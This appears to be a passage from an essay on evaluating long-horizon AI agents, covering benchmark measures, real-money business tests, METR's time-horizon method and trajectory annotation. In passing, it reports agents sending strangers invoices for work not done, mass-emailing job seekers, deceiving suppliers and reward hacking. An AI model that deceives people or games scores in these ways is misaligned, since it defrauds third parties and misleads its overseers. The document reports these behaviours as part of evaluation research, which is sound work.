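Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, try to improve the same starting system. On the general and broad goals, Qwen used 24.9 to 29.0 of its 30 hours, Astra used 3.9 to 7.0, and Sol used about 1.2. In three of its four runs, Sol submitted ten successful changes to the harness. Each accepted change ended a round, so Sol ran out of rounds, at under eight minutes each, rather than giving up early. It also made more tool calls than Qwen on two of the four goals. The hours used therefore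 partly reflect how fast each model works.

An agent that will be scored on a hidden test also needs to know how far to trust its own tests. *OWE-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of long engineering projects, compares each attempt's score on visible cases with its score on hidden ones. Its gain measure is the hidden score of the attempt that did best on the visible cases, minus the hidden score of a random attempt. Its gap measure is the average visible score minus the average hidden score.

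Suppose three attempts score 60, 70 and 80 on the visible cases and 50, 55 and 54 on the hidden ones. The gain is 54 − 53 = 1 point and the gap is 70 − 53 = 17 points. The visible scores here are almost useless for choosing between attempts and far too high for all of them. The agents that Wu and colleagues describe seem to have had both problems, and applying these two measures to Aspire would show which was worse.

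### Agents with a very broad goal or none

Tests with real money leave almost every decision to the agent. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models came up with their own businesses and tried to make a profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales. Several businesses that made sales lost more, including one that made four sales and lost $177.

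An agent that left its money in the bank would presumably have beaten all three models. Any outcome score should be reported with this do-nothing baseline. In the vending simulation, doing nothing ends in bankruptcy, so a positive balance means the agent achieved something. In a 77-hour test where every business loses money, the ranking mostly reflects how little each agent spent.

Outcomes can't rank agents that all score zero. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. The logs are far more informative. One agent sent strangers invoices for work it had not done, another sent mass emails to job seekers, and almost all of them spent most of their time asleep, in one case for over 40 hours straight. Together they spent about $360 of their $2,100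 on transactions, while running the models cost about $2,800, more than the remaining $1,740 could have covered.

Kozachek and Srivastava have come closest so far in this field to removing the goal altogether, with the prompt "Do what you want". Their agents usually read the files and then produced nothing. This result shows what the agents do by default, but not whether they divided their effort badly, because an opportunity cost exists only if one result is worth more than another. Sleeping for 40 hours, for example, wastes an agent's time only if it has been asked to do something, such as earn money.

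A tester can still measure how an agent with no task divides its tokens among activities, whether it does the same in other runs, and whether an unexpected discovery changes what it does next. These measures describe the agent's tendencies and depend heavily on its surroundings, since a folder of overdue reviews or a bank account suggests a task even when the prompt doesn't. Changing the files while keeping the prompt the same would show how much of the agent's apparent initiative comes from such hints.

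### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of long-horizon ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent would have a 50% chance of completing. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours.

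METR measures it as follows:

1. Professionals attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable time.
2. METR chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate set.
3. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

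A logistic curve of this kind has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on tasks of two hours. A horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks close to that length and never solved another third.

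By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates below 16 hours were already very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, for 2019 to 2025.

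The update also includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A long time horizon on automatically marked tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can choose what is worth doing.

The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

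Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why task length does not show how an agent worked

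METR has good reason to expect long tasks to require exploration, because it excludes work that people could easily split into independent parts. Its typical long task is repairing a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent that solves many tasks like this has probably learned something while working on them.

But the horizon depends only on whether the agent succeeds. Suppose a person takes eight hours to make a repair and spends six of them finding the cause. An agent passes whether it finds the cause with a few well-chosen tests, tries 40 patches until one works, or recognises the fault from its training. METR attributes agents' speed partly to their looking things up less and often writing code in one go. A model's horizon could therefore rise because the model needs to explore less, even if it has become no better at exploring.

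The budgets also make the horizon a poor test of allocation. Each run has a limit on tokens and time, but METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model can do, because a tight limit would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But an agent that wastes half its tokens loses nothing as long as it finishes the task. R³-Bench deliberately limits resources to test how well an agent allocates them.

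A tester could learn more from these runs by recording how many tokens the agent had used when it first had a working solution, and by repeating some tasks with a quarter of the budget. If two models have the same horizon with a generous limit but very different success rates with a tight one, they differ in how well they use a budget. The tester could then check the logs to see whether the weaker model used its tokens on reading, failed repairs or checking work that was already correct.

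### Outcome scores and trajectory analysis

A bank balance is hard to dispute because anyone can recalculate it and it doesn't depend on an opinion about how the agent should have behaved. Outcomes like this are therefore the better basis for ranking models, provided there are enough runs and the goal is the one that matters to the user.

Outcome scores still need some judgement, because someone may have to inspect the trajectory to find out what a score means. METR searches its runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others, and several people review the flagged ones before METR changes any score. Andon Labs had to inspect trajectories to discover the deception of suppliers, which the balances did not show.

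Trajectory analysis can identify the cause of a bad result, but people may disagree about the cause. R³-Bench had only one annotator per run. Even with two, a high agreement rate can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two annotators each blame bad allocation for 80 of 100 lost sales, and they give the same answer in 84 cases. By chance alone, they would be expected to agree in 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1).

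Knowing the result can bias annotators too. They might call a large order bold if the run ended with $15,000, but reckless if it ended in bankruptcy. Testers can reduce this bias by showing annotators the record only up to the decision. They also have to choose which decisions to examine, because reading one vending run at ten seconds a message would take 8 to 17 hours. One reasonable choice is to examine every decision that commits a large share of the cash, plus a random sample of the rest.

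A program can calculate many of the measures in the table of vending records without annotators, for example by counting the days out of stock or comparing a price with earlier quotes. People are still needed to judge whether the agent had a good reason for its actions.

A diagnosis is most convincing when correcting the supposed fault improves the outcome. If annotators blame low balances on late orders, the tester can add a daily warning about low stock and run the agent again. A clear rise in the balance over enough runs would support that diagnosis. If the machine stays full and the balance doesn't change, late orders did not cause the low balances.
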